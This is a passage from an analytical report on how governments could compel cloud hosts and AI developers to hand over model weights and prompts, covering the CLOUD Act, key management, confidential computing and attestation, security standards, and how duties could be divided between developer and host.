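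A local operator reduces American access to the customer's prompts, but it may also give Germany access to OpenAI's model weights. Delos, a German company, would be running the model on German soil. If it had a readable copy of the weights, German authorities could order Delos to produce that copy or could seize it in an investigation. The US government can still approach OpenAI, which has its own copy in the United States.

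OpenAI may accept that risk in Germany, where courts are independent and the police would need a legal reason. It might decide differently about a state-linked operator in the Gulf. The local company's independence from its American supplier protects customers from US government demands, but it also gives the developer less control over who can copy the file.

A European developer has more to gain from a sovereign cloud. If Mistral kept the weights of a closed model only with a European-owned host, no American cloud company would have a copy to hand over. But it would lose most of that benefit if it also licensed the model to Microsoft or Google for their catalogues, because American authorities need only one copy that the provider can read. Mistral also has an office in California, so an American court might be able to order the company itself to produce the weights, wherever they are hosted.

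Sovereign hosting might therefore force a European developer to choose between protecting its weights and reaching customers. It could publish older models, license mid-range ones to the American catalogues and keep its best with a European host. But many businesses buy their models from American catalogues, and a smaller developer may need those sales.

Export controls limit what sovereign clouds can do with American models. Mondaq's *EU's data sovereignty response to US AI bans* notes that the June 2026 suspension came nine days after the Commission's proposal and made the sovereignty agenda more urgent. A locally run copy might have kept working for a time after that suspension if the developer could not switch it off remotely. But the US government could have required a licence to export the weights in the first place, and could still have blocked the export of newer versions.

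Level 4 might exclude closed American models even without an export ban. It bars foreign companies from controlling the development of a service's software, and OpenAI alone decides how GPT develops. But EU law defines software as computer code, and model weights are numbers, so a provider could argue that the rule does not apply to them. It would be odd, though, to require European control of a database program but not of the model that reads the database. Parliament and the Council could settle this by mentioning models in the text.

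If the level 4 requirements exclude closed foreign models, defence ministries and other customers at that level would have to use European models or open models whose weights they can download. Running an open model on a European host's machines avoids much of the risk of compelled foreign access, though the customer might have to accept a less capable model.

American developers may limit the choice anyway. Anthropic already withholds its Fable and Mythos weights from Microsoft and is unlikely to give a readable copy of them to a French or German operator it knows less well.

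## Whether encryption leaves the host anything to hand over

Under the CLOUD Act, a host that stores an encrypted file without the key can comply fully with a US warrant and still give investigators nothing they can read. The US Department of Justice's white paper on the Act, *Promoting Public Safety, Privacy, and the Rule of Law Around the World*, calls the law "encryption neutral". The Act gives investigators no new power to make providers decrypt data. It also doesn't stop providers from helping with decryption, or other countries from requiring decryption under their own laws.

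The CLOUD Act mentions decryption only in its conditions for executive agreements, in section 2523 of Title 18 of the US Code, which require those agreements to be neutral on it. Section 2713, which covers American orders, does not mention encryption, so a court would apply the usual test of possession, custody or control. The US Department of Justice says that ownership of the data is irrelevant to this test, and quotes a treaty commentary that treats data as under a company's control if the company can "freely control production" of it. A host that holds both the file and the key can freely produce a readable copy, so a court would almost certainly expect one, but a host that needs the customer's key cannot produce one.

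Other laws can make a company build an ability it lacks. Under a 1994 law, American phone companies must design their networks so that police can tap them. Under the US Code, a court can order a carrier to comply, order its equipment makers to supply the changes needed, and fine either up to $10,000 a day. The 1994 law has little effect on cloud hosts because it exempts online storage and other "information services", but British technical capability notices can apply to them.

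### Who holds the key

Encrypting stored files does not protect a running model, because computing directly on encrypted weights is not yet practical at scale, according to *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025) by Anthropic and Pattern Labs (a security company now called Irregular). A running model therefore always needs a readable copy of its weights somewhere. In the table, "customer" means whoever placed the file with the host. For weights, this is usually the developer.

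| Arrangement | Who controls the key in storage | Who can read the file in use | What an order to the host would probably produce |
|---|---|---|---|
| Host-managed keys | Host | Host | Readable file |
| Customer-managed keys in the host's key service | Host, under rules the customer sets | Host | Readable file |
| Customer-held keys outside the host | Customer | Host, once the customer releases a key | Scrambled file from storage; possibly a readable one while in use |
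| Confidential computing with customer-held keys | Customer | Approved software on a protected machine | Scrambled file, if the hardware protection holds |

By default, the host usually manages the encryption keys. It creates the key, encrypts the file when writing it to disk, and decrypts it when the customer's software requests it. This protects the data if someone steals a disk, but not if a government orders the host to hand it over, because the host can decrypt the file with the same systems it uses every day.

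With customer-managed keys, the customer creates a master key in the host's key service and sets rules for who may use it. A separate data key normally encrypts the weights, and the master key encrypts the data key. When a machine needs the weights, it sends the encrypted data key to the key service, which checks the rules and sends back the decrypted key. The customer gets a record of each use and can disable the master key.

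But the key service runs on the host's machines, and the host's software enforces the rules. Pattern Labs and Anthropic conclude that the host could bypass those rules and decrypt the weights. The host could give a prosecutor the decrypted file by using the master key without ever seeing it. Hosts often answer that the key sits in tamper-resistant hardware from which no employee can extract it, which may well be true but would not stop the host from using it. Customer-managed keys therefore give little protection against a court order, despite their name, though they do protect well against a careless employee.

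A customer can instead keep the master key on its own hardware or with another company. The host then has to ask for the data key whenever it needs the file, and can't read the file if the customer refuses. This works well for backups, old models and training data that nobody is using. It works less well while the model is running, because the host's machine then has both the data key and the readable weights in memory. The customer also has to do some difficult engineering, since an insecure key server would expose the model and a broken one would prevent the service from starting.

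Confidential computing is meant to solve this remaining problem. The customer still holds the master key, but releases the data key to a machine only after a check called attestation proves what software the machine is running and that the host cannot access its memory.

### A protected request, step by step

Suppose a French developer rents machines in Frankfurt from an American host to run a closed model, and a German engineering company uses the model. The developer keeps its key server in Paris. The sequence below combines the design that Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe with the hardware that Nertney and Mandakolathur (2025) describe in *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs*.

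1. The developer encrypts the weights on its own machines and uploads the scrambled file to Frankfurt. The master key stays in Paris, and the host has no usable key.
2. The rented machine starts up. Its GPUs, the chips that do most of the computing, load only firmware (a chip's built-in control software) that NVIDIA has signed. The main processor, made by Intel or AMD, sets up a virtual machine whose memory the host's software cannot read. The system records a hash of the software it loads there.
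3. The virtual machine creates a temporary pair of keys. Anyone can use the public key to lock a message, but only the private key can unlock it, and the private key never leaves the virtual machine.
4. The hardware signs reports of what it is running. Outside services check these reports against known-good versions. Intel's service, for example, checks the processor's report and passes the GPU's to NVIDIA.
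5. The key server in Paris examines the result. If the software is a version the developer has approved, the server locks the data key with the temporary public key and sends it to Frankfurt. The host's network carries the message but cannot open it.
6. The virtual machine unlocks the data key, decrypts the weights and passes them to the GPUs over an encrypted link. The readable weights are now inside the protected machine.
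7. The German company's software checks the attestation for itself and encrypts its prompt so that only the virtual machine can read it.
8. The GPUs compute the answer. The virtual machine encrypts it and returns it to the German company, which has the key to read it.

If a prosecutor served a warrant on the host during this process, the host could produce encrypted weights and prompts, and records of who paid for the machine and when it ran. Intel warns that checking only the GPUs does not give complete protection, so the key server needs valid attestation reports from both the CPU and the GPUs. Attestation normally happens once, at startup, and does not delay each answer, according to NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won't Slow You Down*.

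The hardware for this is already on sale. NVIDIA's *Confidential AI Solutions* lists support on its Hopper, Blackwell and Rubin chips, and AWS, Google and Microsoft all offer some form of protected machine. Very large models are harder to protect because they run on many chips. NVIDIA says its Blackwell systems can protect up to eight GPUs together, and its newer Vera Rubin system can protect a rack of 72. In a talk at the Confidential Computing Summit (2026), the company said that attesting a whole rack as a single trusted system was still a challenge.

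It is harder to find out how far AI companies have adopted the full design. Anthropic's *Confidential Inference via Trusted Virtual Machines* (2025) describes the company's work as early research and does not promise a product. *OpenPcc* (2026), which presents its own open design, criticises Anthropic's paper for offering nothing that others could deploy. It also points out that outsiders can hardly verify Google's Private AI Compute, because Google has published neither the source code nor the finished program.

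### What the protection costs

Estimates of the slowdown vary a lot. *Confidential LLM Inference* (Chrapek, Copik and Mettaz, 2025) measured a 4–8% loss of throughput (the amount of text produced per second) on NVIDIA's H100 chips. *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (Wang, Waqas and Smith, 2026) found larger losses on an H100 rented from Google, about 15% for a small Mistral model and 17% for a larger Qwen model. (The paper reports 17.7% and 21.1% because it divides by the slower speed.) The first piece of an answer also took 22% and 28% longer to arrive, respectively.

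Newer chips seem to lose less performance. NVIDIA advertises 98% of normal performance for its B300, but the chip reached that level in only two of the 14 configurations NVIDIA tested. The losses were still fairly small, ranging from 1.0% to 7.5%.

*Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) helps explain the spread. In its tests on eight B200 chips, computation ran about as fast with the protection as without it, and communication caused the slowdown. Each command sent to a GPU took about 12 microseconds longer because the machine had to encrypt it. A simulated step of text generation that sent 181 separate commands took 2.4 times as long on the protected machine as on an ordinary one. Bundling the commands reduced the slowdown to 4%.

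Asad and Grunseid measured performance losses on real models of 1–3% with well-configured software and 30–40% with some standard software. The loss for training was 10–13%. They work for Confidential.ai and assumed the hardware was secure, but their figures for well-configured systems are close to NVIDIA's. A developer that cares about protecting its weights could probably accept even the 15–17% loss that Wang and colleagues measured, so performance is no longer a good reason to rule out this protection for serving a model.

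### What the developer still has to trust

Attestation shifts much of the developer's trust from the host to the companies that make the chips. NVIDIA builds a secret signing key into each GPU at the factory. Someone who obtained such keys from the chip makers, or persuaded them to vouch for false ones, could make an ordinary machine look like a protected one. The key server in Paris would then send that machine the data key.

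NVIDIA, Intel and AMD are American, so a French developer that uses confidential computing to keep its weights from the US government still relies on companies that government can reach. Moving to a sovereign operator would not change this, since the operator would normally buy the same chips. The US government is not publicly known to have ever demanded a false attestation. Such a demand would be far more drastic than a warrant for one customer's file, because it would damage confidence in the company's chips everywhere.

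AWS's own system, Nitro, has the additional problem that the company receiving the warrant also vouches for the machine, since AWS designs the hardware, runs the machines and signs the attestation. AWS designed Nitro to shut out its own staff, and the security firm NCC Group has reviewed its claim that Nitro does so, as Pattern Labs and Anthropic note. This is good evidence that employees cannot snoop at will, but weaker evidence of what AWS could change if a court ordered it to help.

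A valid signature proves that a firmware update came from NVIDIA, but the developer cannot inspect the update for hidden functions. The developer could configure the key server to require an older version, but that version may have a known security flaw. Developers also have to withdraw approval from outdated versions of their own software, or an attacker could run one and request the key.

The software that decrypts the weights has to be trustworthy too. If the host built it, the developer could not rule out a function that copies the weights out. Pattern Labs and Anthropic recommend letting every party read the source code and repeat the build to check that they get an identical program.

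The host also keeps the machines in its building. Anthropic wrote that, for the time being, it would rely on its hosts for physical security and for the hypervisor, the software that divides a machine among tenants. Researchers with physical access to a machine have recently defeated some confidential computing protections. This is a bigger concern in Abu Dhabi than in Frankfurt, because a government that controls the site and is not bound by independent courts has more opportunity to attempt such an attack.

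NVIDIA's attestation service collects IP addresses and the unique identity of each GPU, even when attestation succeeds. American investigators could probably subpoena these records to learn where and when a protected machine had started, but not what it was running or for whom.

### Protecting weights and protecting prompts

A system can keep a developer's weights from the host and still let the developer read every prompt. Anthropic's 2025 design does something close to this. The weights stay encrypted until they reach a small loader program, which never releases them, so a host that receives an order should have only an encrypted file to hand over.

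Prompts, by contrast, are readable on Anthropic's own server, which processes each request and encrypts it again before passing it to the model. Anthropic says that server's security is equally important, but its design does not cover it. An American prosecutor who wanted a user's conversations could therefore go to Anthropic for whatever it had kept.

Protecting the weights is most useful when the government has power over the host but not the developer. This is the case when the French developer uses an American host, or if Emirati police demand OpenAI's model from a data centre in Abu Dhabi. Protecting them does almost nothing to keep Claude or GPT from the US government, which can send its order directly to Anthropic or OpenAI.

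To keep prompts from the developer as well, the customer must encrypt them directly for the protected machine, as in step 7, and the software there must not save or export them. *Private AI clouds are the future of inference*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, claims that a subpoena to the provider cannot reach queries in such a system. The essay gives a 70% chance that both OpenAI and Anthropic will launch such a system by mid-2027.

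The claim about subpoenas is too strong unless the provider stops keeping readable logs. The human review that Anthropic requires for Claude Fable 5, for example, would be impossible if only the protected machine could decrypt the text. A developer could run automatic safety checks inside the machine instead. Anthropic has suggested that the loader might refuse to run a request without approval from a safety classifier. That would stop some misuse without exposing prompts, but it would make it much harder to investigate a pattern of attacks over several weeks. If the machine exports flagged conversations for review, prosecutors can demand them. Either way, prosecutors can get the names, payment details and session times that the service needs for billing.

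### Whether a court could order the host to change the system

A court can most easily compel a host to decrypt data when the host already has the key. In 2013 the FBI wanted data about one user of Lavabit, a small encrypted email service, and a federal court ordered the company to hand over the keys that protected all its users. The owner first supplied them as 11 pages of tiny print. The court then fined the company $5,000 a day until he provided a usable copy, and he shut the service down. An appeals court upheld the contempt finding in 2014, but only because Lavabit had not raised its main objections in time, so the ruling left the limits of a court's power to demand keys largely unsettled.

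Changing the rules in the host's own key service is only slightly harder. If one command would let investigators decrypt a file, the host would struggle to argue that the file was outside its control.

A court's power to order a host to write new software is much more doubtful. In 1977 the Supreme Court ruled that a judge could use the All Writs Act to make a phone company help install a device that recorded dialled numbers, because the company was closely connected to the matter and its help was necessary and not very burdensome. The 2016 order against Apple relied on the same Act, but a judge in New York refused to make Apple unlock a different phone, so the limits remain unclear. A host could argue that building a way around its own security is far more burdensome than connecting a recording device and would endanger other customers.

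Attestation also makes an order to the host less useful. If the host altered the approved software in Frankfurt, its hash would change and the key server in Paris would refuse to release the key. The host could still shut down the service, but to open the encrypted file it would have to attack the hardware or get help from the developer or a chip maker. A US court could order an American developer to approve the altered software, but it would have much less power over a French developer with no American business.

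Section 702 makes the answer less certain because its directives can require a provider to give any assistance necessary for the collection. The public does not know whether the surveillance court would count changes to encryption as assistance, or whether the government has ever asked for them. The limits argued over in Apple's case may not protect a foreign developer that is a plausible intelligence target.

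### What revoking a key achieves

Revoking a key means telling the key server to stop releasing it. If police in Abu Dhabi switched off and seized the machines that run an American developer's model, the encrypted file on the disks would be useless to the police as long as the developer had revoked the key and nobody had copied it.

Revocation is less effective if the machines are still running. They received the data key at startup and don't need to request it again, so they would keep their readable copy until someone switched them off. A developer could reduce this risk by having the software request permission every hour and erase its memory if the server denies the request. But this would not help if someone had already broken the hardware protection, and revocation cannot retrieve a readable copy that someone has already moved out of the building.

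Who controls the key also affects when access can be cut off. A customer that disables a key in the host's own key service relies on the host's software to stop using it. If the host has already decrypted the file to comply with an order, disabling the key comes too late. A developer that runs its own key server decides when to stop supplying the key. It can also keep the server offline except when a machine needs to load the weights, as Pattern Labs and Anthropic suggest for especially risky models. They also advise against protecting too many copies with one key, because a single leak would expose them all.

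A government can store the encrypted file until it gets a stolen key or a breakthrough in code-breaking makes the file readable. The risk is smaller for weights, because a closed model that is valuable today may be worth little in ten years, but a patient's conversation about an illness could still be sensitive then. Deleting prompts quickly is therefore safer than relying on revoking the key later.

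A developer under American jurisdiction that destroys a key after learning of an order could face contempt proceedings or prosecution for obstruction if that key was the only way to read evidence. Revoking access to the seized machines while keeping the key somewhere safe avoids most of that risk, but a court with power over the developer can then still order it to decrypt the file.

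## How compelled access divides responsibility between developer and host

Cloud companies and their customers usually divide security work under a "shared-responsibility model". The host protects the buildings, the hardware and the software that separates one tenant from another. The customer decides who may log in to its systems, how to configure them and which files to encrypt. AWS calls the host's share security "of" the cloud and the customer's share security "in" the cloud. The host is at fault if a burglar steals a disk from a data centre, but the developer is at fault if its engineer leaves a folder of model weights open to the internet, even though the folder is on the host's machines.

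The division of responsibility between developer and host depends on the cloud product. A developer that rents machines manages nearly everything above the hardware. When AWS runs a developer's model in its Bedrock catalogue, AWS also manages the software, the logs and the working copy of the weights.

Companies use this model to work out who should have prevented an accident or a theft. It is much less useful for compelled access, because a host that hands over a file under a valid warrant hasn't failed at anything. Confidentiality clauses in cloud contracts usually exempt legally required disclosures, and American law protects the host from lawsuits for complying. A developer could therefore lose control of its most valuable file without anyone owing it compensation.

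The developer may not find out about an order for its weights. After a theft, both companies normally want to know what happened, but a gag order stops the host from telling the developer, which then cannot revoke a key, warn its customers or ask a court to limit who may handle the weights. AWS promises to redirect government requests to its customers where it can, but a developer that licenses a model to AWS for its catalogue is a supplier rather than a customer, so it would probably need a separate clause about orders for its weights.

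A contract cannot cancel a valid government order, so a host that had promised never to disclose anything would have to break either its promise or the law. Terms that can be settled before an order arrives are more useful to a developer than a promise to refuse. They can specify, for example, where the host keeps copies, who holds the encryption keys, and how soon the host must notify the developer once a gag order ends.

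### Which attackers the security standards cover

Much of the field's vocabulary for protecting weights comes from *Securing AI Model Weights*, which Sella Nevo and colleagues published at the research institute RAND in 2024. They defined five security levels by the attackers a developer should be able to stop:

- **SL1:** amateurs.
- **SL2:** professional hackers making opportunistic attempts.
- **SL3:** cybercrime groups and insiders.
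- **SL4:** most standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions, such as state intelligence agencies.
- **SL5:** most of the top-priority operations of the most capable institutions.

This scale ranks attackers by their skill and resources, so it doesn't readily account for a government with a court order. A police force with no hacking ability could lawfully obtain from a host what a foreign intelligence service had failed to steal. Some of RAND's recommendations, such as keeping fewer copies of the weights and using confidential computing, would still help because they reduce what a host can hand over. But RAND also expected developers to need help from national security agencies to reach the highest level, and those agencies are part of a government that can issue such orders.

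AI companies later adapted the scheme. Since February 2025, Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework has recommended RAND levels for models with particular dangerous capabilities. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has its own list of security controls. Anthropic created AI Safety Levels (ASLs), which combine protection of the weights with measures against misuse.

Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes how the company applied these protections to Claude Opus 4 that May. Their main aim was to stop people with basic scientific training from using the model to make biological, chemical or similar weapons. Anthropic also committed to being "highly protected" against most attempts to steal the model's weights, including those by criminals, terrorists, corporate espionage teams and its own employees. This commitment covered state-sponsored hackers only if they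 used broad, untargeted methods.

The standard did not cover attacks by states that specifically targeted Anthropic, or by about ten other groups with comparable resources. Anthropic reasoned that the model would not meaningfully increase these attackers' ability to do harm. This is sensible if the worry is a small group building a weapon, since a large state already has weapons experts. It is less convincing if a state wants the model for hacking or military planning.

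Anthropic's standard covered threats from "basic" insiders, who had no access, even for a limited time, to systems that process weights. It excluded "sophisticated" insiders, who had such access or could request it, and "state-compromised" insiders. An engineer whom a government orders to copy a file is arguably closest to the last group, though Anthropic was probably thinking of spies.

Two of Anthropic's new measures show how protection against theft differs from protection against an order. Anthropic required any employee who wanted access to weights to get a second person's approval, and it began limiting how fast data could leave the systems that hold them. At a limit of 10 megabits per second, for example, a one-terabyte model would take more than nine days to leave, compared with 13 minutes at 10 gigabits per second, so security staff would have time to notice. But a host that can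 read the weights could copy them from its own storage to an investigator's drive inside the building, without using the connection Anthropic had slowed.

### The dispute over Anthropic's hosts

In November 2025, Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, argued in *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments* (Habryka, 2025) that the company was probably breaking this standard. (The RSP is Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which contains the ASL standards.) Anthropic had promised to resist corporate espionage teams, but Amazon and Google were running Claude in many ordinary data centres, and Microsoft had just announced that it would offer the model too. Habryka argued that if a senior executive at one of these companies approved a theft, the company's own team would have almost unlimited physical access to the machines. The team could alter access records or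 redirect traffic to a machine it controlled, and then extract the weights.

Habryka cited Anthropic's own paper on confidential inference to show how much a data centre must do to withstand such an attack. He thought most of these measures were not yet standard practice, and inferred that Anthropic's hosts had not fully adopted them.

Jason Clinton, Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, replied that the company applied ASL-3 protections in every cloud environment and had made no exceptions for its hosts. He said he could not discuss specific partnerships. Holden Karnofsky, who also works at Anthropic, said instead that the policy did not cover Habryka's threat, because an update on 14 May 2025 had excluded sophisticated insiders. He thought "insider" could include people at a partner company. He doubted that cloud companies had teams for stealing from their partners, or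 that executives would approve such a theft.

Habryka answered that everyone he had asked took "insiders" to mean people who worked at Anthropic. He estimated that Karnofsky's reading would exclude 2,000 to 3,000 people from the standard, while other readers expected it to exclude 50 to 100. Karnofsky did not think thousands of people at the hosts had authorised access to the weights.

The policy, however, referred to access to "systems that process model weights", which is broader than authorised access to the weights. Karnofsky later acknowledged that he had been thinking of authorised access and did not know why the policy used the broader wording. This strengthened Habryka's case, because if only people with authorised access count as sophisticated insiders, the exclusion does not apply to most of a host's staff, and Anthropic had promised to resist an espionage team made up of them.

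Habryka has the better argument about the wording. Anthropic attached its definitions of insiders to the phrase "internal employees", an odd way to describe people at Amazon. His claim that a host could take the weights is harder to judge. AWS designed its Nitro machines to keep its own staff out, but Clinton's assurance is difficult to check from outside. Habryka did not call Anthropic's choice especially reckless. He suggested that the company make an explicit exception for major hosts, replace the word "insider", or at least define it. Karnofsky agreed to push for a clarification.

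The wording they argued about is no longer current because Anthropic rewrote the whole policy in February 2026. The new version relies on published safety roadmaps and risk reports, where Anthropic could usefully state whether it assumes that each host can read its model weights.

### From a disloyal host to a host under orders

The dispute was about theft, so applying it to lawful orders is an inference. The technical part still applies, because a host that can read the weights on an executive's instruction can also read them under a court order.

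The reasons for thinking theft by a host unlikely do not apply to compelled access. Habryka guessed that there was a 6% chance that Amazon, Google or Microsoft would consider an attempt worth the risk within a year, and Karnofsky would presumably have put it lower. A theft could send executives to prison and ruin the host's reputation, whereas a host that receives a valid order risks punishment for refusing to disclose.

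The controls that developers require from their hosts are also weaker against compelled access. Anthropic requires partners to have protections against insiders, approval procedures for access and multi-party review of code, which should make it difficult for one dishonest engineer to copy a model. But when the host's lawyers have decided that the company must comply with an order, everyone whose approval is needed works for the company bound by that order.

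The inference is weakest for a machine that the host can read only by attacking the hardware. An executive planning a theft could tell a team to try this, but a court might not have the power to. The inference is strong where a host can decrypt the weights with its ordinary tools, as it can in most catalogue arrangements.

A standard that covers every attacker on RAND's scale may therefore still not cover lawful orders. Developers could deal with this by asking whether each host can produce a readable copy without attacking its own hardware, which does not depend on whether the host's staff are honest.

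### What developers have disclosed

Anthropic has had to describe its risks more fully because it plans to sell shares to the public. It filed its prospectus, *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), on 26 October. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* reports that the company warns of data theft by nation-states, state-sponsored hackers and insiders. Attackers might get jobs at Anthropic under false identities or pressure its employees.

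Anthropic also warns investors about the US government. Reuters' *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026) describes an earlier draft of the filing, which covered the order for federal agencies to stop using Claude, the Pentagon's supply-chain designation and the June export restrictions. Anthropic cautioned that similar actions could recur. According to Freedom Bunker's *Anthropic’s Founders Slipped A Chilling Warning Into Their IPO Letter* (2026), the filing also mentions the threat to use the Defense Production Act.

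These warnings describe governments that hack the company or restrict its business. A government that lawfully obtained Claude from a host would cause a different kind of loss, because Anthropic could keep selling the model as before and might not know that the government had it.

Anthropic's prospectus shows how difficult it would be for the company to avoid relying on hosts. According to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*, Anthropic depends on Microsoft, Amazon, Google and Broadcom for computing infrastructure, and warns that major cloud providers also compete with it. Anthropic has also agreed to rent up to $120.5 billion of computing capacity from SpaceXAI, the developer of Grok, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity*. A competitor might welcome a chance to study Claude, but it also has a strong commercial reason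 to protect such a large customer.

Most of Anthropic's data centres are in the United States. TNOnline's *Anthropic cita movimento contra centros de dados nos EUA como um problema* reports that the company is expanding abroad to reduce risks such as local opposition, bans on construction and power failures. This is reasonable, but keeping a readable copy of the weights in another country may also give that country's government power over the copy.

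OpenAI has a similar problem because Microsoft, Amazon and other companies run its models in their catalogues, and OpenAI plans to serve models from Abu Dhabi. In 2024 it called for chips that would keep weights encrypted until the moment of use. If such chips worked as intended, they would protect the weights from thieves and from orders to the host. Google, by contrast, both develops and hosts Gemini, so Gemini's weights can stay within one company unless Google installs them at a customer's site. That doesn't protect them from governments with power over Google itself.

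Google DeepMind's and OpenAI's safety frameworks, like Anthropic's ASL-3 standard, treat the danger to model weights as theft or unauthorised copying. A host that complies with a valid order does neither, and none of the three companies' frameworks was written mainly with lawful orders in mind.

### Calculating who can demand a model

A developer can work out its exposure with two lists. The first contains every company that can produce a readable copy of the weights. The second shows, for each of those companies, which governments can legally bind it. A government that appears anywhere on the second list can reach the model. In mathematical terms, this is the union of the sets:

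Exposure = G(developer) ∪ G(host 1) ∪ G(host 2) ∪ …

Here G(x) means the governments that can bind company x, and only hosts that can produce a readable copy are included. If only the United States can bind the developer, and both the United States and Germany can bind its one host, the exposure is to those two governments.

Encryption can change which companies are able to read a model's weights. If the developer keeps the key and confidential computing works, the host can't read them, and neither can any government that could reach the model only through the host. Selling a company can change which governments have power over it. For example, if an American company sells its German subsidiary to a German company, the subsidiary can still read the weights, but the United States may no longer be able to compel it to hand them over.

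Neither change stops a government that can bind the developer from compelling access. Anthropic is incorporated in Delaware and has its head office in San Francisco, according to its prospectus. It also has its own copy of Claude's weights. The United States can therefore still compel access whether Claude runs on machines owned by Amazon, a French host or an Emirati one. An American developer could avoid this only by destroying every copy it could read, which would leave it without a product.

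The same method helps with choosing hosts. thezvi's *Anthropic Files Its S-1* quotes the *Wall Street Journal*'s list of Anthropic's cloud commitments, which include $111 billion to Google, $110 billion to AWS, $31 billion to Microsoft, and up to $86 billion for two smaller providers, Lambda and Nscale. Lambda is American, so adding it to a list of American hosts would probably not give another government access. Nscale is based in London, so British authorities could compel it to provide access wherever its machines were. But they may already be able to reach Claude through the larger hosts' British businesses, in which case Nscale would not add a government either.

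Amazon and Google have invested heavily in Anthropic, but thezvi notes that they receive Class N shares, which normally carry no votes. They can't use those shares to make Anthropic hand over its copy, so a government's access through either company depends on whether that company, as a host, has a readable copy of its own.

Storing encrypted weights and their key with different companies can mislead a developer that assesses each company separately. Suppose a French developer keeps encrypted weights with AWS and the key with a second American company. Neither company can produce a readable copy alone, so neither would appear on the first list. But the United States can order both to hand over what they have. The developer should therefore list the pair as well, with only the governments that can compel both companies. Giving the key to a company with no American business instead would remove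 the United States from the pair's entry.

This calculation only counts governments, so a country that requires a judge's warrant counts the same as one where a security official can demand the file. It also leaves out cooperation between governments, and it has to be repeated for prompts, which a different company may be able to read. It is mainly useful for showing whether an expensive protection would remove any government from the count.

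### One model at three sites

Suppose an American developer with no business abroad has one closed model and three possible sites for it. Two belong to an American host that does business in the United States and Germany. They are a US region and a German region run by the host's subsidiary. The third is a campus in Abu Dhabi run by a local company with no foreign business. The developer rents machines at each site and keeps its own copy of the weights in California.

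| Site | Who can produce readable weights | Governments that can bind them | If the developer holds the keys and confidential computing works |
|---|---|---|---|
| US region | Developer and American host | United States and Germany | United States |
| German region | Developer, German subsidiary and its American parent | United States and Germany | United States |
| Abu Dhabi campus | Developer and Emirati company | United States and United Arab Emirates | United States |

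Germany appears in the first row because the EU's e-Evidence Regulation also covers files stored in the United States, although the host might object that US law forbids it to comply. For the copy in the German region, police could get a search order and enter the building. The first two rows therefore list the same governments, but Germany could get the second copy much more easily.

If a German company bought the subsidiary, the American parent would disappear from the second row, but the United States would remain because of the copy in California. The sale might help protect a German customer's prompts, but it would not keep this model from the US government.

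The result would be different for a French developer that does business only in France. With an ordinary arrangement in the German region, France, Germany and the United States could all compel someone who holds a readable copy of the weights. Selling the subsidiary to a German company with no American business would end the United States' ability to do so, and keeping the keys in Paris could end Germany's too. Sovereign ownership and customer-held keys therefore protect a European developer's weights more than an American developer's.

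The third row depends most on whether the encryption works. Emirati authorities control the site and could give specialists plenty of time with the hardware. If they broke its protection, the local company would return to the first list and the UAE would return to the result. A German court might hesitate to order an attack on a machine, and the developer could fight such an order in public, but neither is a safe assumption in Abu Dhabi.

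A developer that used all three sites without this protection would be exposed to all three governments. That would remain true if it removed the model from the US region, but removing it from Abu Dhabi would end its exposure to the UAE. With the protection, using Abu Dhabi would in theory expose the developer to no additional government, but it would add the most dangerous way for the protection to fail. The developer would probably be right to keep its best model out of Abu Dhabi unless it had a strong reason to be there.

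### Dividing the duties

The developer should decide where copies of its model are placed, because only the developer knows where all the copies are and how much damage a disclosure would do. When a host offers the model through its catalogue, the host chooses the individual machines, so the developer needs a contract that limits which countries those machines can be in and names any local operator. The developer's home government may also have a say, since it can restrict exports of the weights.

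The developer should normally control the keys too. This leaves the fewest governments to consider and helps the developer detect unusual requests itself. If a host needs the developer's key server to open a file, the server records every request. A gag order could stop the host from explaining an unusual request, but the developer would still have seen it. However, a small developer might run its key server badly.

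The host is the only company certain to know about an order when it arrives, so it has to read the order narrowly and hand over no more than the law requires. A warrant for "all files" in a suspect's account could include a closed model that investigators had not considered. The host should point this out before it copies anything. Prosecutors who want a model's weights should say so in their application, because a judge may not realise that a file contains another company's main asset.

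There is more disagreement over whether the host should also lead the challenge. The host receives the order, must meet its deadline and has the right to object. But the developer has more to lose and knows better why a demand is excessive. The host may also sell to the same government, or compete with the developer. A contract could require the host to raise every reasonable objection and to let the developer take over the case if the court allows it. Large customers can more easily insist on these terms than small ones.

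The host can't be solely responsible for notifying the developer, because the government decides whether to ask for secrecy. A reasonable compromise would be to let the host inform one named lawyer at the developer, who could go to court without telling colleagues. Investigators would object if the developer's own managers were suspects, and a judge could then forbid the disclosure. Secrecy is much harder to justify when the developer is innocent and its weights happen to be in a suspect's account. The secrecy of intelligence directives is harder to change because it is part of the programme.

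The developer needs a record of every time someone decrypts, copies or exports its weights, so the host should keep that record for years and make it difficult to alter. But the host should store as little of its customers' text as safety permits, because a government can demand any conversation the host has stored.

Withdrawal means revoking keys, removing the weights from a site and stopping the service there. The developer should decide when to withdraw, but doing so may be expensive. Anthropic has to pay Google, AWS and Microsoft "regardless of actual usage", according to a *Wall Street Journal* passage quoted by thezvi, so it could take Claude off a host's machines and still owe the money. Future contracts could let a developer move its spending to another of the host's regions if ownership or the law changes. A host cannot promise to delete everything, because investigators may already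 have required it to preserve a copy.

| Duty | Who should have it | Case for | Case against, or limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Placement: choosing sites and operators | Developer | It knows where every copy is and what a disclosure would cost | Hosts choose machines in catalogue services; export law can overrule the developer |
| Keys: controlling who can decrypt the weights | Developer | This takes the host off the list of companies that can produce a readable copy | A small developer may run keys less safely than the host; protection in use depends on the chips |
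| Narrow reading: disclosing only what the order covers | Host, with precise drafting by the government | The host sees the order and can spot unrelated weights | The host may not know which files matter, and has less to lose |
| Challenge: objecting in court | Host first; developer as soon as it may take part | The host has the order and has to meet the deadline | The host may compete with the developer or depend on government contracts |
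| Notice: telling the developer | Host, unless the government shows a need for secrecy | The developer can seek limits on who handles its weights | The developer may be a suspect; intelligence orders often forbid any notice |
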